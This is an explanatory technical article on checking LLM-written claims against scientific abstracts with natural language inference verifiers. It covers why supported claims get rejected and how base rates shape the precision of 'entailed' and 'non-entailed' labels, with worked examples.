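# Checking LLM-generated claims against source abstracts with natural language inference models, and why correct claims are rejected

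## What it means for an abstract to support a claim

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use NLI models to check the summaries and answers that large language models (LLMs) write from scientific papers. The NLI model receives a paper's abstract and a claim that an LLM wrote from it, and labels the claim "entailed" or "non-entailed". The "non-entailed" label is less reliable, because although claims labelled "entailed" often do have support in the abstract, many labelled "non-entailed" do too. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checking models over the same AI-written answers and got very different counts of unsupported citations. They traced much of the difference to strict models that rejected supported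 citations.

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) pairs the claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies" with an abstract reporting that "feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila produces life span extension". Drosophila is a type of fruit fly, and the human annotators marked the claim as supported. The classifier that Wadden and colleagues had trained got it wrong. A person wrote this claim, but an LLM could easily produce the same sentence if asked to put the abstract in plain words.

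The same thing happens with claims that an LLM did write. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had an LLM extract claims from a chatbot's answers, then used an NLI model to compare each claim with the sentence it came from. From the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998", the LLM extracted the claim "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998". The NLI model labeled the claim neutral because that sentence alone doesn't show what "it" refers to. The sentence before it does, so the text as a whole supports the claim.

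### Entailment and the models that detect it

In NLI, the evidence is called the premise and the statement being tested is called the hypothesis. Here, the premise is all or part of the abstract, and the hypothesis is the LLM's claim. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) used toy examples to teach the labels to their annotators in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. The premise "The weather is rainy and the wind is blowing" entails "The weather is rainy". It is neutral towards a claim that the rain is causing floods, because it doesn't mention flooding. A premise that gives a concentration as 80% contradicts a claim that gives it as 90%.

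An NLI model outputs a probability for each of the three relations, and the most probable relation usually becomes the label. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, point out that a sentence that entails a claim with probability 0.95 gets the same "entailment" label as one that does so with probability 0.60. Someone who only wants to know whether the abstract supports a claim can merge neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailed" label, which then covers both claims that the abstract contradicts and claims that it doesn't address.

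Most of these models are encoders, neural networks that process premise and hypothesis together and output probabilities instead of text. A common choice is DeBERTa, which developers fine-tune (train further) on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on three such collections: MultiNLI, which covers many genres of English; a version of FEVER, whose claims annotators made by altering Wikipedia sentences; and ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool earlier models. None of the three consists of scientific abstracts. Encoders are attractive because they need few computing resources. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) used a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, almost twenty times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter LLMs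 in the same system, and it ran in under a gigabyte of graphics memory.

A verifier is any model that judges whether a text supports a claim. NLI classifiers are one kind, and others are small models trained specifically for fact-checking and general LLMs prompted for a verdict (LLM judges).

Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) note in *WICE* that SNLI, an NLI dataset of sentence pairs from 2015, was originally meant for evaluating how well systems represent meaning. From about 2019, researchers began using NLI models to check generated text. They ranked machine-written summaries by correctness, validated the output of question-answering systems, and compared dialogue with its sources. In *Verif.ai* (2024), a question-answering system for the scientific literature, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the dataset of Wadden and colleagues checks LLM-written answers against abstracts. Kamoi and colleagues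 warn that many NLI datasets still have short premises, often a single sentence, so models trained on them are poorly suited to longer documents.

### What counts as support

Researchers define support differently. For Metropolitansky and Larson, a text entails a claim if the truth of the text guarantees the truth of the claim. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), which re-tested five automatic checkers, requires the document to fully support all the information in the claim. Wadden and colleagues used a more practical standard, requiring annotators to identify a rationale, meaning a minimal set of sentences that a domain expert could reasonably take to imply the claim when reading them in the context of the abstract.

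The definitions differ in how much background knowledge they allow. On a purely logical reading, the rapamycin sentence does not entail the claim, because the words "fruit fly" do not appear in it. A domain expert supplies the link without noticing. Wadden and colleagues also allow larger inferences. In one of their examples, an abstract on a coronavirus treatment reports a fall in viral load, and they accept this as evidence of a favourable clinical response, although the abstract never makes that connection. Metropolitansky and Larson are stricter. They marked a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover" as not entailed by a passage that mentioned the Curiosity rover, because the passage did not link the rover to NASA.

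These rulings are easier to reconcile if one separates the knowledge a reader needs to understand the text from the facts a claim adds to it. Knowing what Drosophila means is part of understanding the sentence, whereas NASA's ownership of the rover is an extra fact that the passage does not state. Abstracts are full of technical vocabulary, so a standard that excluded all background knowledge would support very few plain-language claims. The sensible standard is whether a careful, informed reader would accept the claim based on the text. Some cases are still hard under this standard, because inferring slower ageing from a longer life is a looser step than reading Drosophila as fruit fly, and a strict reader might object to it.

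A claim can also be partly supported, because LLMs often put several facts into one sentence and the source may back only some of them. Kamoi and colleagues measured partial support in sentences from Wikipedia, after filtering out the easy ones. They split each sentence into smaller claims and had workers compare these with the web pages that the sentence cited. In their development set, the pages supported 56% of the smaller claims but only 33% of the whole sentences, and another 55% of the sentences had partial support. Ordinary NLI datasets have no label for partial support, so such sentences would be labeled neutral. If an LLM's claim contains four correct details and one invented one, "non-entailed" is therefore the right label, even if it seems harsh.

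Because no formula settles such cases, researchers score verifiers against human judgements, called gold labels. But human annotators sometimes disagree. When Wadden and colleagues had 232 pairs labelled a second time, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues got a kappa of only 0.30 between two subject experts, who chose the same label for 55% of the claims. These claims were the harder half of their data, on which the first expert had disagreed with an automatic checker. One would look for wrong rejections among these same claims, so a single expert's opinion is weak evidence that a verifier erred.

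### The abstract, the full paper and the truth

A verifier that has only the abstract as its premise can check only whether the abstract supports the claim. It can't determine whether the full paper supports the claim or whether the claim is true. People who check LLM output often confuse these three questions.

An abstract leaves out most of a paper. If an LLM with access to the full text reports a side effect that appears only in the results section, "non-entailed" is the correct label relative to the abstract, even though the claim accurately reports the paper. How much this matters depends on the claims. Abstracts contained most of what a verifier needed on the test used in *DeepSciVerify* (2026), a system for checking scientific citations. A GPT-4 baseline that used abstracts alone scored 82.2 on Micro-F1, an overall measure of correct verdicts, and a version that also extracted passages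 from the full papers scored 83.3.

An abstract can support a claim without establishing that the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues ran their system on the claim that the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir had produced favourable clinical responses against coronavirus. It found one abstract that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Both labels can be correct because each describes how one abstract relates to the claim. According to Wadden and colleagues, deciding whether such a claim is true would require a team of experts to carry out a systematic review. A claim can also be true without being supported by a given passage, as in the NASA example.

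Oukelmoun and colleagues call agreement with a given source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. Goo and colleagues tested how well a faithfulness verifier can also check factuality. They ran their verifier on 843 items from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset whose labels record whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. Agreement between the verifier and those labels was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.02. They had expected this, because a passage can support a claim whichever conclusion the study reached.

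### SciFact, the standard test

Much of the evidence about verifiers and abstracts comes from SciFact, a dataset that Wadden and colleagues introduced in 2020. They sampled articles from well-regarded journals, covering fields from basic biology to clinical medicine, and collected sentences in later papers that cited those articles. Annotators turned each citing sentence into one or more atomic claims, each about a single finding. They did not see the cited article's abstract, so they could not copy its wording. Few papers cite a finding to deny it, so an expert also wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not".

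Annotators then read each claim alongside the cited abstract and chose one of three labels. They never judged a claim they had written. The dataset has 1,409 claims and a corpus of 5,183 abstracts.

| SciFact label | Meaning | Closest NLI label | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | The abstract contains evidence for the claim | Entailment | 556 |
| REFUTES | The abstract contains evidence against it | Contradiction | 337 |
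| NOINFO | The abstract contains no evidence either way | Neutral | 516 |

Wadden and colleagues chose abstracts over full papers partly because people can label them faster. Earlier attempts to use full papers had also gone badly. In one biomedical project, expert annotators who had to find the relevant passages in whole articles reached only 21.7% agreement. Abstracts were usually enough, since annotators found evidence in 63% of them. For many of the remaining 37%, the evidence is presumably in the body of the article, because scientists had cited those articles for the finding in question.

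SciFact's claim writers had not seen the abstract, whereas an LLM that summarises an abstract is given its text. The share of unsupported claims in SciFact therefore does not measure how often LLMs make errors. The dataset of Li and colleagues is closer to real use, with 4,592 claims from the answers of Scopus AI, a commercial research assistant, and the abstracts that those answers drew on. But the organisers had an LLM insert errors into 65% of the claims to balance the labels, so the error rate in this dataset does not reflect real use either.

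### Four possible outcomes

Once each claim has a gold label, every verdict falls into one of four groups. The last two columns of the table give the standard statistical names for these groups. The names depend on which class the researcher treats as "positive".

| Gold label | Verifier's label | Outcome | If "supported" is positive | If "unsupported" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Entailed | Correct acceptance | True positive | True negative |
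| Supported | Non-entailed | **False rejection** | False negative | False positive |
| Unsupported | Entailed | **False acceptance** | False positive | False negative |
| Unsupported | Non-entailed | Correct rejection | True negative | True positive |

A false acceptance lets an invented or distorted claim through, while a false rejection discards a supported claim or sends it to a person for unnecessary review. Users can raise the threshold, the score above which a claim counts as entailed, to stop more unsupported claims, but this also rejects more supported ones.

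The terms "false positive" and "false negative" cause confusion because papers differ on which class is positive. People who build hallucination detectors usually treat "unsupported" as positive, since that is what they are trying to detect. Oukelmoun and colleagues do this, and in one of their tests, on summaries of news articles, their detector had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.58. It flagged every summary that contained a hallucination, but 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful to the article. They would call those false positives. Godbole and Jia treat "supported" as positive, so they would call the same mistakes false negatives.

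Goo and colleagues measure both directions in one paper. They use "recall" for the share of supported citations that a verifier accepts and "catch rate" for the share of unsupported citations that it flags. "95% recall" is therefore ambiguous on its own. For a verifier scored on supported claims, it means that only one in twenty was wrongly rejected, but for a hallucination detector it means that 95% of unsupported claims were flagged, and any number of supported claims could have been flagged too.

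## How a claim and an abstract become a label

An NLI model labels one pair of texts at a time, so checking an LLM's summary of an abstract takes several steps. The user splits the summary into claims, rewrites any claim that makes no sense on its own, and chooses how much of the abstract to use as the premise. The model scores each pair, and a rule combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold to assign the label. Any of these choices can change the label, even when the model, the claim and the abstract stay the same.

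### Splitting the summary into claims

Most systems use an LLM to split the text into claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues ask theirs to extract up to ten claims per answer and copy each one exactly as written, even if it looks wrong. Without that instruction, the LLM might correct an error while extracting a claim, and the verifier would then check a claim that wasn't in the original text.

It isn't clear how finely to split a sentence. If each fact gets its own label and the system accepts the sentence only when every fact passes, one invented detail among four correct ones should be enough to reject it. But splitting also adds checks. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites LLM-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that each break down into 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

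They also tested whether splitting each claim into its facts improves accuracy. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims labelled correctly and the share of unsupported claims labelled correctly. Guessing scores 50%. With GPT-4 as the verifier, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. With smaller verifiers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

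Most of those claims were single sentences, and splitting probably matters more for longer texts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines three models' answers. On multi-sentence news summaries, it got 15 verdicts right that one of the three models got wrong on its own. AI agents that reviewed these cases attributed eight of the corrections to reading the summary one sentence at a time.

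How well the text is split into claims also affects the accuracy of the verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter LLM to split text. Verdicts on the model's claims were more accurate than verdicts on claims from standard splitting prompts, with an average balanced accuracy of 71.37% across six test settings. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) cites evidence that factuality scores depend on which method produced the claims, which makes splitting errors hard to distinguish from the verifier's errors.

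After splitting, some claims still depend on their neighbours. "It also lowered blood pressure" is hard to check if the drug's name was in the previous sentence. In decontextualisation, an LLM rewrites such claims to include the missing name. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of their verifiers became more accurate. They suggest that models can often infer what a pronoun refers to if the document is about the right subject. That would usually be true when a summary is checked against its own abstract. Still, Oukelmoun and colleagues call pronouns separated from their referents the main bottleneck in their system.

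### Choosing the premise

The premise can be the whole abstract, a chunk of several sentences, or one sentence at a time. The choice depends partly on the model's input limit, which for many encoders is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the premise and claim combined. A 250-word abstract normally fits, and a full paper never does. A long abstract full of chemical names may not fit, because such names break into many tokens.

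When the input is too long, the software typically cuts off the end of the premise. With a 600-token abstract and a 40-token claim, it drops about 130 tokens of the abstract, roughly the last three or four sentences. Those sentences usually contain the results and conclusion, which most claims are about. The model then receives a premise that doesn't address the claim and may correctly label the pair neutral, so the user gets a false rejection with no sign that text was missing.

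The encoder versions of MiniCheck avoid truncation by splitting a document at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 400 tokens. Most abstracts fit into a single chunk, so these models usually read the whole abstract at once.

Some developers go further and use single sentences, because standard NLI models were trained on short premises. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) found that such a model judged news summaries better sentence by sentence than against whole articles. This advantage may not carry over to abstracts, which are much shorter than news articles.

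### Scoring a pair

For each premise and claim, the encoder produces three raw scores: z₁ for entailment, z₂ for neutral and z₃ for contradiction. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Systems commonly turn these probabilities into a label in one of two ways, which can give different results. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.20 for contradiction. A system that picks the most probable relation labels the claim entailed, but one that requires an entailment probability above 0.5 labels it non-entailed.

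### Combining the scores

If the premise is the whole abstract, there is only one score. Otherwise the system has to combine several. Let A(d, c) be the entailment score of abstract d for claim c, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the pieces of the abstract. The most common rule takes the highest score:

A(d, c) = max over k of A(dₖ, c)

The reasoning is that one supporting piece is enough, even if the rest of the abstract doesn't mention the claim. The rule therefore relies on a single piece containing all the evidence. Each additional piece also gives an unsupported claim another chance to get a high score by accident.

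Averaging the pieces' scores is less sensitive to flukes, but it would reject almost every supported claim, because most sentences in an abstract are irrelevant to any given claim. If one sentence out of ten entails the claim with a score of 0.98 and the other nine score 0.02, the average is 0.12.

Averaging over claims causes the opposite problem. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the three sentences of a summary have maximum scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5 even though its last sentence is unsupported. Scoring the whole summary against the whole document did even worse in this example, giving an entailment probability of 0.91. Both results are a good reason to label claims separately.

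Other rules use more than the highest sentence score. Laban and colleagues trained a small layer that uses the full distribution of scores, which raised average balanced accuracy on six news-summary datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues weighted each sentence by its relevance to the claim.

The last step is to turn the verifier's score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. Many systems use 0.5, and Tang and colleagues found that this works well for most verifiers because their scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. They found an exception in the trained layer of Laban and colleagues, which averaged 71.3% with a threshold tuned for each dataset but 62.1% with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Anyone using an unfamiliar verifier should therefore test a few thresholds on claims that people have already labelled.

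### A worked example

Here is an invented abstract:

1. Poor sleep is common among nurses who work night shifts.
2. We randomly assigned 120 night-shift nurses to wear amber or clear glasses on the journey home for six weeks.
3. The amber group slept 41 minutes longer per day than the clear group.
4. Alertness at work did not differ between the groups.

Suppose an LLM writes: "In a six-week randomised trial, night-shift nurses slept longer if they wore amber glasses rather than clear ones." The abstract supports this claim, but it gives the design in sentence 2 and the result in sentence 3. The scores below are made up to show how the rules work. Taken separately, the abstract's four sentences score 0.02, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.03.

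| Premise and rule | Made-up scores | Result | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, average | 0.02, 0.22, 0.41, 0.03 | 0.17 | Non-entailed |
| Single sentences, maximum | 0.02, 0.22, 0.41, 0.03 | 0.41 | Non-entailed |
| Sentences 1–2 and 3–4, maximum | 0.23, 0.43 | 0.43 | Non-entailed |
| Sentences 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, maximum | 0.23, 0.92, 0.43 | 0.92 | Entailed |
| Whole abstract | 0.94 | 0.94 | Entailed |

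The error comes from checking the claim against each sentence separately, not from the model's scoring. A low score for sentence 3 is correct, because the sentence mentions neither a trial nor six weeks and so doesn't entail the claim. Larger chunks can also fail, since a chunk boundary between sentences 2 and 3 would separate the two facts. Overlapping chunks solve the problem here, but they would fail if the two facts were further apart.

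Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let this claim pass, but it would also let incorrect ones pass. If the LLM had written "twelve-week" instead of "six-week", sentence 3 would probably have scored about the same, because it doesn't include the trial's length.

Splitting the claim works better. Sentence 2 entails "The study randomly assigned night-shift nurses to wear amber or clear glasses for six weeks". Sentence 3 comes close to entailing "Nurses who wore amber glasses slept longer than nurses who wore clear ones", but a reader needs sentence 2 to know that "the amber group" refers to glasses. Splitting therefore works best when the abstract states each fact in a self-contained sentence.

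### A current example: decomposed entailment

HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids having to choose one premise size. An LLM splits the answer into claims, and the software divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal parts. That gives at most 31 passages, ranging from the whole text down to small groups of sentences or single ones. A DeBERTa model compares every claim with every passage. Each claim's score is its best entailment probability minus its best contradiction probability, and the two can come from different passages:

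Score(c) = max over k of P(entailment | dₖ, c) − max over k of P(contradiction | dₖ, c)

HallDetect scores the whole answer by subtracting the geometric mean of the claim scores (the nth root of the product of n scores) from 1, and flags the answer as hallucinated if the result is 0.5 or more. A low score pulls a geometric mean down more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.42, so HallDetect would flag the answer. If any claim scores zero or less, it flags the answer regardless of the other scores.

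For the abstract about nurses, HallDetect would compare the claim with the whole text, both halves and all four sentences. The whole abstract has the highest entailment score, 0.94. If no passage has a contradiction score above 0.05, the claim scores 0.89 and easily passes. But if the model gives sentence 4, which reports no difference in alertness, a contradiction score of 0.45, the claim's score falls to 0.49 and HallDetect flags a supported claim. Including the whole abstract therefore doesn't rule out false rejections, because any of the smaller passages can still produce a misleading contradiction score.

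HallDetect catches more errors than a single check of the whole text. On news summaries, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for the "hallucinated" label was between 0.73 and 0.77, depending on which LLM extracted the claims. The same DeBERTa model scored 0.64 when given the whole article and summary at once. In that setup it found only 52% of the hallucinated summaries, but 83% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated, a higher precision than HallDetect's.

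That comparison doesn't show which part of HallDetect helped, because both the claims and the premises differ. The news articles were also 700 to 800 words long and the DeBERTa model truncated long inputs, so the whole-text check may have left out the ends of the articles.

HallDetect did less well elsewhere. Nearly four in five of the dialogue summaries it flagged were faithful to the source. On PubMedQA, the biomedical dataset, its F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.67, while a simple measure of text similarity scored 0.60. The PubMedQA figures deserve less weight because the dataset's original labels don't record whether a claim is supported. Oukelmoun and colleagues designed the system to miss as few hallucinations as possible, accepting more false alarms. They did not compare it with MiniCheck, but they call that comparison their most important next experiment.

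### Verifiers trained for the task

Checking a claim like the one about the nurses requires a model to combine facts from several sentences. Existing NLI datasets have few examples of this, so Tang and colleagues generated their own.

One of their claims is that more than 5,000 people from a migrant caravan were sheltering in the Tijuana Stadium, which can hold 3,000. GPT-3.5 split the claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. For the stadium's capacity, one sentence says that it used to hold 1,500 people and the other says that renovations doubled its capacity. GPT-4 then combined all the sentences into a passage without stating the conclusion, so a reader has to calculate the figure of 3,000.

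To make unsupported examples, GPT-4 rewrote the passage with one sentence left out. Without the sentence about the renovations, the passage still mentions the caravan, the stadium and a capacity, but it no longer supports the figure of 3,000. The training data therefore contain the same claim labelled "supported" with one passage and "unsupported" with a very similar one. To get both right, a model has to check that every necessary fact is there, not just look for shared words. GPT-4 also checked whether the new passages still supported the claim, and Tang and colleagues discarded the 53% that did.

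A second set of examples uses real news articles. GPT-4 summarised part of an article in one sentence, and Tang and colleagues then deleted sentences from that part one at a time, checking after each deletion which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They trained three models on 7,000 examples of each kind, and trained two of them on a further 21,000 examples from ANLI, the adversarial NLI dataset.

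The largest model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on their benchmark, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Without the synthetic examples, it reached only 59.9%. The synthetic examples helped even though some of their labels were wrong. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 80, and about a fifth of the labels differed from their consensus. The synthetic passages averaged 164 to 189 words, close to the length of an abstract.

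AttrScore, which Xiang Yue and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps three labels instead of two. A claim is attributable if the reference supports it, contradictory if the reference contradicts it, and extrapolatory if the reference contains too little information to decide. A reviewer can then prioritize contradictions over claims the abstract doesn't address. Yue and colleagues tried prompting LLMs and fine-tuning smaller models on data from related tasks, including question answering and NLI.

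Small verifiers can also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to do this. It scored 78.1% on the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, while a version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. The reasoning model had trained on the benchmark's development examples, which gave it an advantage over verifiers that had never seen such data. On SciFact, which it was not trained on, it scored 64.7%.

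### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt that contains the abstract and the claim. According to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), most fact-checking studies use LLMs this way, with at most a few examples in the prompt.

The prompt sets some of the behaviour that a classifier learns in training. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tell their LLM judges to use only the evidence supplied and to pay close attention to numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". The judges read all the retrieved sentences together, while the DeBERTa model in the same study reads them one by one. A judge could therefore connect the two sentences about the nurses without a rule for combining scores. Current LLMs can usually read an entire paper at once, so the user can choose between the abstract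 and the full text based on the question.

The main drawback is cost. In 2024, Tang and colleagues spent $107 to check about 13,000 claims with GPT-4 and $0.24 to check them with their largest MiniCheck model. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* gives similar estimates of up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with small models on the user's own hardware. Tang and colleagues cut the cost of one test from $16.70 to $6.72, with almost no change in accuracy, by having GPT-4 judge all the sentences of a summary in one request.

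Panels of small models trade some performance for a lower price. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 system that combines ten open-weight judges. It scored about 2.9 points below a leading LLM at roughly 1/64 of the price.

### The leading verifiers in 2026

The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues created. It now has eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims, drawn from news and dialogue summaries, search-engine answers, Wikipedia and similar material. None of the datasets consists of scientific abstracts, so its ranking of models is only a rough guide to how well they check claims against abstracts.

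In November 2026, "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, held the top five places. Hobbs and Hinson list nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs at 79.5%, Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0%, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev at 78.7%, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra at 78.5%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, scored 79.51%. Its margin of error is about one point either way, so the order of the leaders means little.

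Their errors are more informative. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three unnamed component models on 2,992 of the claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

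The balanced accuracies are within about two points of each other, but the LLM rejected 20% of the supported claims and decision model A only 10.5%. The LLM also caught many more of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore falls in between, partly because it counts a contradiction only if two of its models agree. It also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Over the full benchmark, that rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

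## How precision and recall differ between the two labels

To judge how far to trust decision model A's "non-entailed" label, a user needs to know what share of the claims are unsupported, as well as Hobbs and Hinson's figures for the model. If 4% of the claims in a batch were unsupported, about 20% of the model's rejections would be right, compared with about 87% if half the claims were unsupported.

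### Four measures

Precision is how often the verifier is right when it assigns a given label. Recall is the fraction of claims truly belonging to that label that the verifier labelled correctly. Each of the two labels has its own precision and recall.

| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of "entailed" | What share of the accepted claims are supported? | correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false acceptances) |
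| Precision of "non-entailed" | What share of the rejected claims are unsupported? | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false rejections) |
| Recall on supported claims | What share of the supported claims did the verifier accept? | correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false rejections) |
| Recall on unsupported claims | What share of the unsupported claims did the verifier reject? | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false acceptances) |

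The precision of "entailed" is the share of accepted claims that are supported, while recall on unsupported claims is the share of unsupported claims that are rejected. They are easy to confuse because false acceptances lower both. Neither formula includes false rejections, so a paper that reports only these two measures leaves out that error, even though it may seem to cover both labels.

A verifier can have perfect precision on "entailed" and perfect recall on unsupported claims while rejecting almost every supported claim. Suppose 960 claims are supported and 40 are unsupported, and a verifier rejects everything except one supported claim. Its precision on "entailed" is 100%, because the only claim it accepted is supported. Its recall on unsupported claims is also 100%, because it rejected all 40, but 959 of its 999 rejections are wrong.

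Real checkers can show a milder version of this pattern. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested a program (not an NLI model) that traces numbers in AI-written papers to the experiments behind them. Human annotators agreed with 92% of its certifications, but they could also trace 57% to 72% of the numbers it didn't certify, depending on the sample.

### A worked example

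Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 claims from abstracts, of which 960 are supported and 40 are not. The verifier rejects 15% of the supported claims (144) and accepts the other 816. It rejects 80% of the unsupported claims (32) and accepts the other 8.

The verifier therefore labels 824 claims "entailed", and 816 of these labels are right, a precision of 99.0%. It labels 176 claims "non-entailed", but only 32 of these labels are right, a precision of 18.2%. A user who trusted every label would conclude that 17.6% of the LLM's claims were unsupported, when the real figure is 4%.

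Now give the same verifier 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims.

| | 960 supported, 40 unsupported | 500 supported, 500 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 816 | 425 |
| False rejections | 144 | 75 |
| False acceptances | 8 | 100 |
| Correct rejections | 32 | 400 |
| Precision of "entailed" | 816 of 824 (99.0%) | 425 of 525 (81.0%) |
| Precision of "non-entailed" | 32 of 176 (18.2%) | 400 of 475 (84.2%) |
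| Share labelled "non-entailed" | 17.6% | 47.5% |

The verifier still rejects 15% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. Only the base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported, has changed. In the first batch, the "non-entailed" label is wrong more than four times in five, but in the second it is the more reliable of the two labels. The first batch also has 18 false rejections for every false acceptance, while the second has more false acceptances than false rejections.

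The share of claims labelled "non-entailed" also follows from the two error rates. In the first batch, the verifier rejects 15% of the supported claims, which make up 96% of the batch, and 80% of the unsupported claims, which make up the other 4%. It therefore labels 14.4% + 3.2% = 17.6% of all claims "non-entailed", and most of these are in fact supported. Even if every claim were supported, it would still label 15% of them "non-entailed". Someone who knows both recalls can reverse this calculation to estimate the real share of unsupported claims.

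### High precision without skill

The 99.0% precision of "entailed" is only three percentage points better than chance, because 960 of the 1,000 claims in the first batch were supported. Labelling the claims by coin toss would, on average, mark 480 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones as "entailed", which is a precision of 96%. Accepting every claim would also give 96% precision, and its overall accuracy would be 96%, compared with 84.8% for the verifier.

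A better test is how much a label changes the probability that a claim is unsupported. In the first batch, 4% of all claims are unsupported, compared with 1% of those labelled "entailed" and 18.2% of those labelled "non-entailed", which is 4.5 times the base rate. The verifier's rejections are therefore useful for choosing which claims to check first, but deleting every rejected claim would mostly remove claims that are supported.

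Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, describe the same problem with a program that detects economic announcements by scanning stock index futures prices for sudden moves. They first ran it on the dates of scheduled Federal Reserve meetings. All 126 of its detections were correct, but no other result was possible because every date had a real announcement. By their calculation, the same program would also accept 36% of time windows in which nothing had happened. Likewise, if nearly all the claims in a test are supported, a verifier's high precision on "entailed" is weak evidence of how it treats unsupported claims.

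### The general formula

Let *u* be the base rate, *S* the recall on supported claims and *U* the recall on unsupported claims. Out of *N* claims, *uN* are unsupported, and the verifier correctly rejects *U* × *uN* of them. The other (1 − *u*)*N* are supported, and it wrongly rejects (1 − *S*) × (1 − *u*)*N* of them. To get the precision of "non-entailed", divide the correct rejections by all rejections. *N* cancels out:

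Precision of "non-entailed" = *uU* / [*uU* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *S*)]

The same reasoning gives the precision of the other label:

Precision of "entailed" = (1 − *u*)*S* / [(1 − *u*)*S* + *u*(1 − *U*)]

Here are the results for the verifier in the example, with *S* = 0.85 and *U* = 0.80:

| Base rate (unsupported claims) | Share labelled "non-entailed" | Precision of "non-entailed" | Precision of "entailed" |
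|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 57.1% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 84.2% | 81.0% |

Most of this verifier's rejections are right only if more than about 16% of the claims it checks are incorrect. When a better LLM writes the claims, fewer of them are incorrect, so a smaller share of the rejections are right.

The formula also shows that when unsupported claims are rare, reducing false rejections raises the precision of "non-entailed" far more than catching the remaining unsupported claims. In the batch with 40 unsupported claims, catching all 40 instead of 32 would raise precision only from 18.2% to 21.7%. If the verifier still caught 32 but wrongly rejected 5% of the supported claims instead of 15%, precision would rise to 40%.

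*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found this with models that look for made-up references in scientific papers. These models check a reference's title, authors and other details rather than entailment, but the arithmetic is the same. GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of the faulty references and 41% of the valid ones. On the benchmark, 54% of the references were faulty, so about 71% of its flags were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 48% of the faulty references, but just 5% of the valid ones. If only 2% of references were faulty, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right, compared with 4% of GPT-5.1's.

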